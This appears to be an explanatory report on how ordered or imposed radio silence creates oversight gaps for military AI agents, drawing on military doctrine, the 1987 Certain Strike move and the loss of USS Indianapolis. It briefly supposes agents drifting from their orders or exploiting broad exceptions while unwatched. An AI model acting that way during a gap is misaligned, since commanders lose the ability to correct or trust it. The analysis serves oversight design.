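# Radio Silence and Lost Communications as Authorized Gaps in the Oversight of Military AI Agents

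## What radio silence and lost communications suspend

Radio silence is a period in which a military unit does not transmit, usually because its commanders want to hide it from an enemy. Units also lose contact against their commanders' wishes when an enemy jams the link, a radio breaks or a hill blocks the signal. For most of radio's history, the silent unit was a ship, an aircraft or a column of vehicles with people aboard, and commanders relied on those people to act sensibly until contact resumed. Armed forces now leave software to operate out of contact too. Some of it steers drones and unmanned vessels by fixed rules, and some consists of AI agents, systems that run on a general-purpose AI model and that plan and take actions through tools or vehicles.

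Most proposals for keeping AI agents under control rely on someone being able to see what an agent is doing and stop it. During radio silence, that may be impossible for hours or days, and the chain of command may have planned it that way. How much control is lost depends on why the unit is silent and whether it can still receive messages.

### Why forces stop transmitting

Military doctrine treats radio silence as one form of emissions control, or EMCON. The U.S. Army's *Electromagnetic Warfare Techniques* (2023) gives the US joint doctrine definition of EMCON as the "selective and controlled use of electromagnetic, acoustic, or other emitters". Its purpose is to let commanders direct their forces as well as possible while limiting detection by enemy sensors, interference among friendly systems, and enemy interference with a deception plan. Because the definition includes acoustic emitters,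 EMCON covers sonar and noise as well as radios.

Detection is the main worry. An enemy can locate a transmitter without reading its messages, so encryption is no protection against this. Two receivers in different places can each measure the direction a transmission came from, and the transmitter sits roughly where the two lines cross. The U.S. Army ranks this kind of location and targeting as the greatest threat to command communications at the tactical level. In current conflicts, about eight minutes pass between the detection of an emission and the impact of artillery on its source, according to the U.S. Army's *Multi-Domain Operations Range Guide for Company Grade through Field Grade Leaders*.

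*Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* (McGovern, 2025) notes that Russian forces in Ukraine have located drone control stations by their radio signals and then shelled them. McGovern, a US Army captain who has commanded a cavalry troop, regards command posts, supply trains and maintenance points as the most vulnerable because they tend to stay put and emit signals steadily. Cheap first-person-view drones have made even a single vehicle worth hunting. An enemy who knows which frequencies a unit uses can also jam them or feed false signals into them.

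The other purposes in the definition matter less often, but they explain some orders that would otherwise look odd. Friendly units that share a frequency can drown each other out, which the Army calls frequency fratricide. A commander can also use silence to mislead the enemy. McGovern describes ordering some units to go quiet while others transmit more freely, so that a feint looks like the real attack. Even a rise in encrypted traffic can reveal an operation, because an enemy who cannot read the messages can still count them.

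Radio silence hides only radio emissions. Satellites and drone cameras can still see tanks whose crews are silent. The Cove's *If you emit, you die*, a paper on the command posts of an Australian brigade, criticizes the brigade's practice of emission control (EMCON) on the same grounds, because controlling only radio signals leaves other signatures for an enemy to find. A commander who orders silence is therefore certain to give up control in return for only partial concealment.

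### Levels, and who sets them

EMCON is adjustable, and an article from the U.S. Naval Institute compares it to a dimmer rather than an on/off switch. In the article's naval examples, a force can turn off everything, blend in by running only the kind of commercial navigation radar that thousands of civilian ships carry, or let one ship use its radar and share the picture with the others over a data link. Once battle is fully underway, the ships have little left to hide and turn everything on.

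The services number these settings differently. The U.S. Army has five levels and advises commanders to treat level 3, amber, as the baseline during operations. The scheme in Murphy (2013), a report on a U.S. Air Force refueling exercise, has four. EMCON I allows open transmission, EMCON II limits voice communication, EMCON III forbids radio communication but allows certain emitters, such as transponders and navigational aids, and EMCON IV shuts down both radios and emitters. Level 3 is therefore routine for an Army unit, but a tanker crew at EMCON III cannot use the radio to talk. Software that took an EMCON level as an input would also need to identify which service's scheme the level came from.

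In the Army, the commander sets the emission control level according to the tactical situation and can relax it. A table lists every emitter in the unit and what it may do at each level. The commander decides those restrictions with advice from the electromagnetic warfare officer and the signal staff. At sea, ships take direction from the task group, the squadron or standing instructions. A US Navy ship warns its shore station before a scheduled silence when it can. If a ship goes quiet without notice, the shore station keeps listening on the ship's frequencies.

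Much of this happens before an operation starts. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *If You Transmit, You Are Targetable* recommends that officers in training state the emissions posture for each phase of a plan, and it treats a plan without this information as incomplete. The order may also include reporting windows, when a silent unit may or must transmit. The silence therefore has conditions, and everyone involved often knows in advance when it will start and end.

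As the levels tighten, McGovern writes, commanders lose the ability to direct movement, pass on guidance, coordinate changes and get frequent updates. The risk of firing on friendly troops also rises, because the digital map that shows where everyone is depends on constant transmission. He concludes that strict levels suit defense, area security and logistics better than a fast combined attack, in which the plan changes often and units have to talk.

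Crews under radio silence rely on preparation in place of communication. In the March 2013 exercise, four KC-10 aircraft closed to about ten feet from four KC-135 tankers and took on fuel for roughly fifteen minutes at more than 420 miles per hour, under emissions control. Murphy's *Silent flight makes 'boom' in refuel mission* reports that crews can need a week or more to prepare for such a mission, but only the day before for a normal one. One of the pilots thought these missions easier than ordinary ones because the crews had worked through the difficult parts so thoroughly. He added that last-minute contingencies called for an experienced crew. This is the method's weak point, since a briefing can settle only what somebody thought of.

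When orders no longer fit the situation, armed forces rely on commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and desired end state. This is part of a broader practice called mission command, in which the officer on the scene decides without first asking permission. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, this takes trust up and down the chain of command. The basis for that trust is much less clear when the subordinate is a machine.

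### Ordered, imposed and physical silence

Planners use the term DDIL (denied, degraded, intermittent or limited) for poor communications, whatever the cause. The term is useful to engineers, who need equipment that copes in any case, but it groups together situations that differ a lot for oversight.

During an ordered silence, the link works, but the unit's own command has told it not to transmit. The unit could still call at any moment, though this would break the order and might give away its position. A human crew in serious trouble often would call.

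In an imposed silence, a unit has lost its link through jamming, damage, distance or terrain. Distance alone can be enough, since very high frequency (VHF) radio, a standard band for ground units, is usually ineffective beyond 30 kilometers. Jamming acts on receivers. It drowns out the wanted signal at the receiving antenna, so a message gets through only if its signal is strong enough there. The U.S. Army gives the example of an enemy tank company under jamming. The tank crews are close enough together to hear each other and coordinate, but the signal from their distant command post is too weak to hear over the noise.

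A group of drones or software agents in the same position could keep sharing information and dividing up work after losing contact with their supervisors, and communications might seem fine from inside the group.

A unit can also lose contact without noticing. In what the Army calls subtle jamming, the radio sounds and seems normal, but incoming messages don't arrive. Operators may blame a faulty radio. When they suspect interference, the Army's drill has them first check the frequency, cables and encryption, then ground the radio or disconnect the antenna. If the noise persists without an antenna, the fault is probably in the radio. Units also have a fallback plan that lists primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication, which they try in order until they reach somebody. An autonomous system would need some version of both procedures, since the absence of messages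 is weak evidence of its cause.

Physical silence comes from the medium. Sea water absorbs radio waves at all but the lowest frequencies, so a submerged vehicle has no ordinary radio link. Nobody ordered the silence and there is no jammer to defeat. Everyone knows about it beforehand and can plan for it as they would for an ordered silence, but if the vehicle meets something unexpected, it has to come up or release a buoy before it can ask for help.

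These conditions can occur together, and an ordered silence can then hide a loss of communications until the next scheduled report. Suppose a unit under orders not to transmit is also jammed. Headquarters expects no reply to its messages, so it does not notice that they aren't getting through. The unit expects long periods without messages, so it does not notice the problem either.

### Listening silence and complete loss of contact

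Under radio listening silence, a unit may receive messages but may not transmit. A radio that only receives emits very little that an enemy could detect. Naval forces have long used this practice, with shore stations broadcasting warnings of the enemy's position to ships that listen with their transmitters off and do not reply. *Training Your Unit on Spectrum*, a practitioner's training plan for company and battery commanders, includes a timed drill in which units move from normal operations to listening silence and then to complete shutdown.

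A headquarters can therefore cancel a mission during listening silence. It cannot confirm that the cancellation arrived.

Modern equipment makes it harder to listen without transmitting. The transceivers of the Joint Battle Command-Platform, the US Army's digital map and messaging system, transmit and receive continuously whenever they have power, so a crew can stop them from transmitting only by stopping them from receiving as well. McGovern therefore recommends that crews switch them on, or uncover them, only in reporting windows. Many data links have a similar problem, because the two ends keep exchanging acknowledgments. If supervisors can reach an AI agent only through a two-way network, an order not to transmit will in practice cut off all contact unless the agent has a separate receiver for orders.

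### What oversight consists of

"Oversight" is a loose word that can be broken into four functions. Giving orders means that supervisors can send the unit a new task or change the old one. Watching means learning what the unit is doing while it does it. Intervening means stopping or correcting a particular action in time to matter. Reviewing means examining the records once contact has returned.

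| Kind of silence | Giving orders | Watching | Intervening | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered: listening silence | Yes, without acknowledgment | No, except through other sensors | Blind: a stop order can arrive, but headquarters may not know it is needed | Yes, if the unit keeps records |
| Ordered: complete shutdown | Only at agreed times | Only at agreed times | Not between those times | Yes, if the unit keeps records |
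| Imposed: jamming, damage, distance, terrain | Usually not | Sometimes, if only the unit's receiver is jammed | Usually not | Uncertain: the unit may never return |
| Physical: for example, under water | Not while submerged | Not while submerged | Not while submerged | Yes, if the vehicle returns |

People tend to overestimate their ability to intervene. Intervening requires a way to send a command and a reason to send it, and the reason normally comes from monitoring the agent. During listening silence, operators can still send commands, but they usually lack the information to know when one is needed. A second aircraft or a satellite can provide that information if it is in a position to observe the agent.

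Actions taken during most kinds of silence can still be reviewed afterward, but review comes too late to prevent them and depends on what the silent party recorded. An investigator can compare a ship's log with what several crew members remember, while a machine's records may be the only account of what it did while out of contact.

### Weapons with fixed logic and agents that plan

How much a communications gap matters depends on what the machine might do while nobody is watching. US policy, which has separate rules for weapons that lose contact with their operators, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Such a system is often not the extreme case when it comes to communications gaps, although the definition makes it sound like one.

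A munition might circle over a set area, search for the emissions of one type of radar, and dive on a match. Its designers and the officer who launches it decide beforehand what it will attack, where, and for how long. If the link fails, it behaves the same way, but nobody can call it off. It can still make terrible mistakes, such as confusing one emitter with another or attacking the right radar when it is next to a hospital. Testers can look for such mistakes in advance because the munition can do only a few things.

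An AI agent gets a goal and works out the steps itself. If an officer asks one to find and track a supply convoy, the agent chooses which drone to send, which database to query, and what to try when the first idea fails. The officer approved the goal without seeing the steps, most of which did not exist yet. Each action also changes the situation in which the agent picks the next one, so a plan that looked reasonable in the first hour may have become a different plan by the sixth. Supervisors ordinarily catch that drift by checking in now and then, which they cannot do during a silence.

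Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, object to calling a whole system autonomous when only some of its functions are. A vessel may navigate on its own but have no authority to fire. An agent may plan a search and then hand a target to a munition with fixed logic. It makes more sense to ask which functions a machine may perform without contact than whether the machine is autonomous.

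The U.S. Naval Institute article proposes using an uncrewed ship as a radar picket, which radiates and sends out what it detects while the crewed ships around it stay silent. Because the picket has no crew, nobody dies if the enemy finds it. It transmits more than anything else in the fleet, so its supervisors can follow it closely. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Network Optional Warfare* instead values unmanned systems partly for their stealth, and treats silence as a tactical commander's choice for each platform and mission. It would hold armed unmanned systems to the same tasking and constraints as any other trusted participant. People would supervise them through intermittent links, which is the hard part of the proposal because supervisors receive nothing from a system while it is silent.

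### When the gap is part of the plan

People who run software systems normally treat a loss of monitoring as a fault, and they restore the feed or shut the system down. Under emission control (EMCON), the same silence is a sign that a unit is following orders. Headquarters can learn almost nothing from it about how an agent is doing, because an agent that is working well and one that has gone badly wrong are both silent. Shutting the system down at the first missed message is sensible elsewhere, but under EMCON it would defeat the purpose of the order.

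An oversight gap is a period in which supervisors cannot watch an AI agent, cannot intervene, or both. When commanders authorize such a gap, the consequences depend partly on what the agent can do during it and partly on what the commanders settled before it began.

Lost communications may become ordinary. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons will leave it with poor or no connectivity in most future operations. He sees AI as one way to keep operating despite these threats, for instance with systems that keep tracking a target after losing contact with their operator. He also warns that the technology is advancing faster than the authorities, testing practices and training its users need, and he wants the Pentagon to clarify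 who holds authority over an AI system at each stage of its life cycle.

This advice about what to prepare for is weaker than a forecast, since a force loses little if it plans for bad links and gets good ones. The report's supporters include the defense contractor Leidos and AI companies with an interest in the subject, though the council says it kept control of the content. Still, the advice is consistent with what Army and Navy writers report about jamming and direction finding. Daniels is writing about links that an enemy breaks, so the hours when US commanders order their own units to keep radio silence are additional.

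## A US Army division moves under radio silence, 1987

In 1988, the US Army's 1st Cavalry Division moved two combat brigades and their support units across northern Germany under radio listening silence, with their transmitters silent. The move was part of Certain Strike, the field maneuvers of REFORGER (Return of Forces to Germany), an annual exercise in which the United States flew troops to West Germany to show that it could reinforce the country in a crisis. According to McGovern, the division moved 4,534 vehicles, 813 of them tracked, over 150 kilometers in 42 hours. The columns followed three routes from a staging area to a tactical assembly area, where units prepare before going into action.

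McGovern dates the move to 1988, but Certain Strike took place in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *80,000 in NATO Games* reported its start that September. About 80,000 NATO troops took part over ten days. Warsaw Pact observers watched them under a 1986 agreement that let each side send observers when the other held maneuvers with 17,000 troops or more. The radio silence was therefore practice, so a column that gave away its position would not be shelled, and a lost driver could stop and ask for directions.

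### What replaced the radio

The division rehearsed the move first. McGovern considers this exercise essential to the result because it gave the units a shared understanding of the plan before radio silence kept them from discussing it.

Military police and teams from the division's operations (G-3) and logistics (G-4) staffs handled in person much of the supervision that normally goes over the radio. They waited at the halts where vehicles refueled or stopped for maintenance, controlled the traffic, dealt with problems and passed on only the reports that the division needed. They could see which vehicles had arrived, talk to the crews and hand over changed orders without a radio transmission. Between halts, the division could still broadcast to its columns, but the columns did not reply.

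This worked partly because a road march involves few decisions. The division had settled the routes and the destination in advance. With about 1,500 vehicles per route, if it split them evenly, the likely problems were breakdowns, wrong turns and traffic jams. Planners can foresee these problems and post people where they will probably occur. McGovern, who draws on a 1989 article by Major Michael Everett in the Army magazine *ARMOR*, calls the move successful but gives no count of lost vehicles or of crews who broke the silence. The case is good evidence that a large force can do this once, but much weaker evidence about how often it would work or what would happen if an enemy interfered.

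The US Navy had a harder time when it tried something similar. Between 1956 and 1972 it ran two series of experiments, HAYSTACK and UPTIDE, in which ships spread out and transmitted as little as possible to escape simulated Soviet submarines and aircraft. The fleet relied on common doctrine and included subordinate commanders in the planning, so that they knew the objectives before contact ended. *Doctrinal Shortfalls in Navy Mission Command* (Virgadamo, 2019) cites a report on one of the UPTIDE exercises, which found that emissions control (EMCON) had led to poor exchange of information between the commander and his dispersed forces.

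### How a battalion does it now

McGovern wants armored battalions and cavalry squadrons to write their own standing operating procedures for EMCON, so that a whole unit can change its emissions on a brief order. He found little in the Army's unclassified doctrine on how to do this, and no sample procedure.

In his version, crews transmit on their radios only during reporting windows. These windows should be irregular, because an enemy with direction-finding equipment soon learns the location and timetable of a radio that comes on every hour from the same hilltop. Units therefore vary the schedule of their radio calls, situation reports and remote meetings, and avoid repeating the same place, frequency and duration. Both ends have to know the schedule beforehand. Headquarters can then learn something from a missed window, but not from silence between windows.

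The procedure also reduces radio traffic. Crews compose messages before they transmit, use brevity codes and set the lowest power that will reach the receiver. They can instead run a wire or carry a written copy by hand. Commanders consider whether they need each required report. They also rely more on mission-type orders, which give a subordinate a task and its purpose but leave the method open, so that fewer questions come up later.

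McGovern acknowledges that radio silence means less control over maneuver, fewer updates and a greater danger of firing on friendly troops. He infers that danger from the protection the shared digital map gives when it runs without restrictions, but he doesn't quantify it. He thinks that in a combined attack the benefit of having several radio systems working probably outweighs the threat from enemy electronic warfare, so a commander should often accept the risk of detection and keep transmitting. He also asks the Army's training centers to collect data on these trade-offs.

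Cutting reports is riskier with an AI agent than with a cavalry troop. A commander can drop a lieutenant's routine report because the lieutenant will probably recognize an unusual event that headquarters needs to hear about. With an agent, someone has to establish beforehand that it can distinguish such events from routine ones.

### Mission command

Mission-type orders are part of mission command, a wider approach that developed because battlefields had grown too large for one person to see. Wellington could watch a battle through his spyglass and gallop to the decisive point. Schaub (2017) recounts in *Mission Command and the United States Navy* that armies later in the nineteenth century had spread out too far for this, so their commanders handed decisions to subordinates closer to events. The Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke wanted those subordinates to receive definite tasks but choose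 the means themselves. Commanders kept control by requiring every action to support their intent.

Schaub, an Army major writing at the Naval War College, borrows a distinction from the historian Martin van Creveld. An organization facing uncertainty can try to process more information, or it can reorganize so that it needs less. Mission command takes the second approach, which makes it well suited to radio silence, when more information is not available.

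There is less evidence for mission command's superiority than its popularity suggests. Researchers at the Swedish National Defence College had teams fight simulated fires under different command arrangements. In one, the commander directed the units, and in another, the units acted on their own unless the commander stopped them. The second arrangement did better overall, but all of them did equally badly when there were many units and heavy time pressure. Virgadamo, a Navy officer, describes this as limited support for mission command, although he argues elsewhere in his thesis that acting unless stopped is different from mission command. The researchers varied the number of units and the pace but not the quality of the communications link, so their result has little bearing on radio silence.

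Virgadamo's main argument is that nobody can run a centralized system when communications links are down, so it hardly matters which system is best when they work.

### Command by negation

The US Navy calls its own practice command by negation. A subordinate announces an action and goes ahead unless a superior vetoes it. In a carrier strike group, for example, separate officers handle air defense and strikes on land targets under one overall commander. They save time because they don't have to wait for approval, and the commander can still overrule them.

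Officers disagree about whether command by negation is just the Navy's name for mission command. General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in 2012 that the services were using different phrases for the same idea, and Navy doctrine traces the practice to captains who had to act alone because they were far from home with poor communications. Schaub replies that the two approaches share decentralized execution but differ in most other features, above all in how much communication they need. He overstates his case when he describes command by negation as requiring approval for every action by default, since subordinates may act unless they are vetoed.

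Virgadamo is more exact about the weakness, which is that the commander must know what the subordinate is doing and be able to get a veto through. He concedes that on paper the Navy's arrangement can work without communications if the commander's intent is clear. But then nobody can veto anything, and the arrangement becomes mission command.

During listening silence, the subordinate is not allowed to announce the action, so the commander can send a veto but has no reason to. Under jamming, either the announcement or the veto may get lost. In all of these cases the subordinate hears nothing, just as when the commander agrees.

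A missing veto becomes weaker evidence of a commander's approval as more exchanges fail. Suppose, for illustration, that she would veto one in ten of the actions her subordinates propose. If every exchange gets through, she has accepted every action that goes ahead. If half fail at random, she would have vetoed about one in nineteen of the actions that go ahead. If none get through, the figure is one in ten, which is how often she disagrees with her subordinates anyway, so they learn nothing from the absence of a veto.

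Requiring an explicit "yes" removes the ambiguity but stops all work during a silence, because no answer can arrive. A commander has to choose between these defaults before contact ends, and the sensible choice will differ between actions such as changing course and opening fire.

Engineers could easily build command by negation into an AI agent, which would announce its next step, pause, and continue if no operator objected. This might be a reasonable design with a working link and an attentive operator. During a silence, however, the agent could log hundreds of unopposed steps, and an investigator reading the log later might think an operator had approved them. The log would at least need to show whether anyone could have received each announcement.

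### What people bring to a silence

Machines can have some of what a commander relies on when she lets people go silent: shared training, legal accountability, colleagues who can object and, in a case like Certain Strike, physical contact at the halts.

People who train together need fewer messages because they can predict each other. Before the United States entered the First World War, William Sims, who later led its naval forces in Europe, had the ship commanders of a torpedo flotilla work out their doctrine together. Virgadamo writes that they needed fewer signals because they understood the assumptions behind his orders. An AI agent can study the same doctrine and rehearse a plan in simulation thousands of times, far more often than any crew. Copies of one model also begin with the same training, so a commander avoids the problem of one crew being trained worse than the others.

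Rehearsing with people also shows the commander where the plan is confusing, because a captain who doesn't understand it will ask. An agent that has misread its orders might act correctly in every rehearsed case and go wrong only in one that nobody tried. The rehearsal applies only to the version of the model that took part, so if engineers update the model the night before, it is a bit like replacing the crew.

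The prospect of legal punishment can affect what soldiers do while nobody is watching. A lieutenant who fires on a farmhouse during radio silence knows that investigators may question her afterwards and that she could face a court-martial. An agent has no career or freedom to lose. The law can still hold the officer who sent it responsible, which gives that officer good reason to be careful before the silence begins, but the officer's liability can't change the agent's decisions once it is out of contact. Developers can train a model to avoid conduct the law forbids, but its compliance then depends on how well the training worked.

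Members of a human crew can also resist their commander. An American M1 tank has a crew of four, and if the commander orders something plainly wrong, the others can argue, refuse, or give evidence later. Engineers can imitate part of this by putting a second model aboard the vehicle to check each plan, which requires no link to headquarters. The second model must be able to block an action, and it should differ from the agent it checks, because two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Even a good checker checks only for problems its designers anticipated, whereas a gunner may object to an order that seems wrong to him even if he cannot name the rule it breaks.

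Physical contact is the easiest of these to carry over to AI agents. At a refueling halt, a soldier could connect a cable to an unmanned truck and copy its log, load a new order or switch it off, without producing a radio signal that an enemy could detect. Planners could also add halts solely for oversight. But a drone doesn't stop on the way to its target, and a submerged vehicle has no halts unless someone arranges to meet it. Soldiers at a halt can usually see that a driver is exhausted, but they couldn't tell by looking at a truck that its agent had drifted from its task. They would need tools for reading the agent's plans, and the skills and time to use them.

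### Should an AI agent count as a subordinate?

There is a good case for giving AI agents mission-type orders during radio silence. Armies have spent some two centuries learning to control people they cannot see, and it would be odd to ignore that experience because the subordinate is software. An AI agent also suits such orders better than older machines with fixed logic did, because it can read a statement of purpose and choose its own means, which is roughly what Moltke asked of his officers. The alternative is a detailed script, and scripts tend to fail at the first event their writers left out. Virgadamo's point about availability applies here too, since a commander without a link can't supervise closely. The Naval Postgraduate School has similarly proposed treating armed unmanned systems like any other trusted participant.

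But mission command depends on much more than how commanders write their orders. Schaub argues that the Navy would have to change how it selects, trains, educates and promotes officers before mission command could work. In January 1941, Admiral Ernest King told the officers of the Atlantic Fleet to stop dictating how subordinates should carry out their tasks. Schaub writes that overly detailed control still contributed to failures at Guadalcanal more than a year later, and that it took three more years of war to produce the leaders King wanted. If an order to use initiative had so little effect on professional officers, a commander shouldn't expect a well-phrased order to make an agent trustworthy.

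Experienced officers can also misread their commander's intent. Before the Battle of Leyte Gulf in 1944, Admiral Chester Nimitz told Admiral William Halsey to cover and support the forces landing in the Philippines. Under the plan, destroying major portions of the enemy fleet would become the primary task if the chance arose. Halsey went after the Japanese carriers and left the San Bernardino Strait unguarded, which opened the approach to the landing force. Virgadamo suggests that Halsey, who had missed the Battle of Midway because of shingles, was eager for a decisive victory. He thinks a task with a fixed doctrinal meaning, such as "block", would have kept Halsey near the strait.

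That may understate the problem with the order, which contained an exception broad enough to defeat its purpose. Even without a missed battle to make up for, an AI agent could follow the exception just as Halsey did. Virgadamo's remedy, a small vocabulary of tasks with agreed definitions, seems at least as useful for AI agents as for human commanders.

The analogy with subordinates is therefore most useful as advice on preparing orders, which should state the purpose, define the task and be rehearsed with whoever will carry them out. It gives less support for letting an agent use its own judgment when out of contact. Officers usually earn that freedom over years of supervised work, and an agent could perhaps earn it too, one type of task at a time. The agent's record would come almost entirely from periods when somebody was watching, as an officer's largely does, but commanders have long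 experience of how people behave when left alone and only a few years' experience with AI agents.

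## The loss of USS Indianapolis, 1945

On 31 July 1945, staff at a US Navy port in the Philippines could see that the heavy cruiser USS Indianapolis had not arrived, just as soldiers waiting at the halts during Certain Strike could see which vehicles had turned up. The officer who noticed did not report it because he thought his orders ruled out such reports. The ship had sunk in the Philippine Sea a day and a half earlier.

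### The sinking

The Indianapolis had just carried parts of the Hiroshima bomb to the island of Tinian. It left Guam for Leyte on the morning of 28 July and was due at 11:00 on 31 July. The crew, about a quarter of them new, were to train at Leyte for the invasion of Japan. The ship had no escort because kamikaze attacks off Okinawa had left the Navy short of destroyers, and because staff in the Marianas thought the danger from submarines on that route was negligible.

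Shortly after midnight on 30 July, the Japanese submarine I-58 hit the cruiser with two torpedoes. The cruiser sank in twelve minutes, according to the Navy Department's *The Sinking of USS Indianapolis* (1946). Operators in both radio rooms tried to send a distress signal, but investigators found no station that had received one. The U.S. Navy's *Court of Inquiry, Guam, 13 August 1945* (1945) concluded that no signal had left the ship. The Navy Department later acknowledged that one might have.

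About 800 men went into the water, most with only a life jacket or a floater net, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Loss of USS Indianapolis (CA-35)*. The men saw aircraft on each of the next three days, but the crews were looking for submarines and flew too high to notice them. On 2 August the pilot of a patrol plane, Lieutenant Wilbur Gwinn, went aft to see if he could fix an antenna and noticed an oil slick below. He followed it and found about thirty survivors, some 83 hours after the torpedoes struck. The court called the sighting accidental.

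Of the 1,195 men aboard, 879 died and 316 survived. Hulver and Vladic give these totals in *Setting the Record Straight*, which corrects a Navy list that had one man too many. The extra man was a radio technician who had boarded in California and left half an hour later, but the clerks had recorded only his arrival.

### How a missing cruiser was marked as arrived

The headquarters on Guam and Leyte each kept a plotting board of ships at sea, where staff marked the estimated position of the Indianapolis every day. On 31 July the staff on Guam took the ship off their board, and the staff on Leyte recorded it as arrived. This was routine for warships, which staff assumed had reached port on schedule unless they heard otherwise. The entry on Leyte remained until the message about survivors came in.

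The routine followed from Pacific Fleet Confidential Letter 10CL-45 of 26 January 1945, which contained the sentence "Arrival reports shall not be made for combatant ships." The Seventh Fleet, which ran naval activities in the Philippines, had issued an identical instruction. The instructions were meant to reduce radio traffic and improve security. About 1,100 fighting and merchant ships were at sea in the western Pacific, and the communications center on Guam handled an average of 18,000 messages a day.

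This was a security rule on reporting rather than emissions control, since it barred one kind of message but left ships free to call for help. Under the same letter, commanders were to report, when the military situation permitted, if they strayed more than 40 miles from their route or if their arrival time changed by more than three hours. Like an ordered silence, however, the rule led headquarters to stop expecting word that a ship was safe.

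Lieutenant Gibson, the operations officer at the port of Tacloban on Leyte, knew at once that the cruiser had not arrived. The letter telling ports not to report arrivals did not mention non-arrivals, and Gibson inferred that ports were not to report those either. The Navy Department maintained that the letter's drafters had taken every care to make the wording clear, but conceded that Gibson's inference showed it could be misread. The U.S. Navy court found the same belief among staff of the Philippine Sea Frontier, the regional headquarters.

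The inference was bad but understandable. A rule meant to keep ship movements off the air would seem to cover reports of both arrivals and non-arrivals, but one meant to reduce message traffic would cover only arrivals, because hundreds of ships arrive for each one that goes missing. Gibson could not tell from the sentence which reading was correct.

The rule still allowed a check on missing ships. The port director on Guam worked under the same Pacific Fleet letter, and he normally told his headquarters about any warship that was twelve hours late. Nobody on Leyte had set up such a check. The court found no instructions there on what to do if a warship failed to appear, and no one directly responsible for keeping track of all shipping.

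### The other causes

The court named the lack of a distress message as the primary cause of the delay in rescue. It called Leyte's failure to ask about the ship a contributing cause, which it attributed mainly to the two fleet letters. The reporting rule therefore explains why nobody looked for the cruiser, but it had nothing to do with the sinking.

Several other people might have noticed that the Indianapolis was missing. Rear Admiral Lynde McCormick was supposed to arrange the cruiser's training, but his communications staff never decoded the message telling him so. He left Leyte for exercises about an hour before the ship was due, and assumed he would find it there when he got back on 2 August. Vice Admiral Jesse Oldendorf, off Okinawa, knew that the ship would report to him on arrival but had not received its departure date. Technicians planned to test a new radio teletype with the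 ship and could not reach it. They blamed the equipment, which was unfamiliar and hard to operate, and did not try an ordinary channel.

Each of them had a harmless explanation for hearing nothing, and each explanation was plausible given what that person knew.

On the sinking, the court blamed the captain, Charles McVay, for not steering a zigzag course, though it acknowledged that an enemy with radar could often attack a zigzagging ship anyway. It recommended a court-martial. Nimitz (1945), in *Fleet Admiral Nimitz's Recommendation for Reprimand*, disagreed and proposed a letter of reprimand. The Navy still tried McVay, convicted him of negligence and remitted the sentence. The submarine's commander testified that he could have sunk the ship even if it had zigzagged, according to the Department of War's *Worst Navy Disaster at Sea Led to Safety Changes*. The Navy also reprimanded Gibson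 and two senior officers of the Philippine Sea Frontier, who it thought had supervised their inexperienced juniors too loosely.

### What a missing report tells a supervisor

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows what headquarters lost when it stopped expecting reports. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of voyages run into serious trouble, that a sound ship reports its arrival 98% of the time, and that a ship in trouble manages to send a report 10% of the time.

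Out of 10,000 voyages, 100 are then in trouble and 9,900 are sound. Of the ships in trouble, 90 send no report. Of the sound ships, 198 also send none, because a radio fails or somebody forgets. That makes 288 missing reports, and 90 of them come from ships in trouble. As a formula:

P(trouble | no report) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.31

A missing report raises the probability of trouble from 1% to about 31%, which is easily enough to justify a phone call or a search plane. The increase is large because silence is 45 times as likely from a ship in trouble (90%) as from a sound one (2%).

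Now suppose that nobody expects either kind of ship to report. All 10,000 are silent and 100 of them are in trouble, so the probability stays at 1% and a supervisor learns nothing from the silence. She also loses the reassurance of a report, which under the first arrangement would have lowered the probability of trouble to about 0.1%.

Two variations matter for the design of a check:

| Reporting arrangement | Silent ships in trouble | Silent sound ships | Chance that a silent ship is in trouble |
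|---|---|---|---|
| Sound ships report 98% of the time, ships in trouble 10% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Sound ships report only 80% of the time, ships in trouble 10% | 90 | 1,980 | 4% |
| Nobody expects a report | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Ships in trouble report as often as sound ones (98%) | 2 | 198 | 1% |

Careless reporting causes much of the same harm as a ban on reports. In the last row, the trouble does not affect the ability to report, so a missed report is no evidence of trouble.

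When a ship is authorized to keep radio silence, its silence raises no alarm, whether it has sunk, had an engine fault or been taken by a crew that has abandoned its orders. The staff on Leyte went further and treated silence as good news, assuming that the Indianapolis had arrived because it was scheduled to.

Without the alarm, other evidence is also easier to dismiss. Within sixteen hours of the sinking, the Pacific Fleet's advance headquarters had intelligence that a Japanese submarine had sunk something close to where the Indianapolis should have been. Staff discounted it because Japanese claims were often false. The Navy Department thought searchers might have found the survivors within a day of the sinking if staff had believed the intelligence.

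Their skepticism was reasonable for an isolated claim. If such a claim is ten times as likely when the ship is in trouble, then by itself it raises the probability of trouble from 1% to about 9%. If headquarters also knows that an expected report is missing, the same claim raises the probability from 31% to about 82%, provided that the two are independent given the ship's true condition. The claim came in before the cruiser was due, but staff who learned on 31 July that the ship was late could have reconsidered the claim then.

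### What the Navy changed

On 3 August, while ships were still searching for survivors, the Philippine Sea Frontier ordered ports to report any warship five hours overdue. In September Nimitz promised a revised fleet letter with specific instructions for handling ships that failed to arrive. According to *Navy Lessons Learned from Sinking of Indianapolis* (Hulver 2016), the Navy also required escorts for ships with crews of 500 or more and stopped letting captains decide whether to zigzag. McVay pressed for better survival gear, including parachute flares and bright yellow rafts.

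The overdue time is the most important change for units out of contact. It allows a unit to stay silent but sets a time after which its silence is no longer treated as normal. The unit does not have to transmit, because someone at the destination can look for it and report it overdue. Five hours also fitted the existing rule, under which a ship running more than three hours late should already have announced a new arrival time if it could.

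Under the Military Sealift Command's later *Movement Report Instruction* (1992), the Navy's supply and transport ships can stay silent at sea and still be checked on. A ship files its route and schedule before departure and need not transmit at sea while it keeps close to that plan. A computer estimates its position, much as the staff with the plotting boards did. But the ship must report its arrival at once, and if no report comes, a reporting center has to investigate. The center first queries the ship and the command's office nearest the destination, then headquarters.

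### What an overdue time cannot detect

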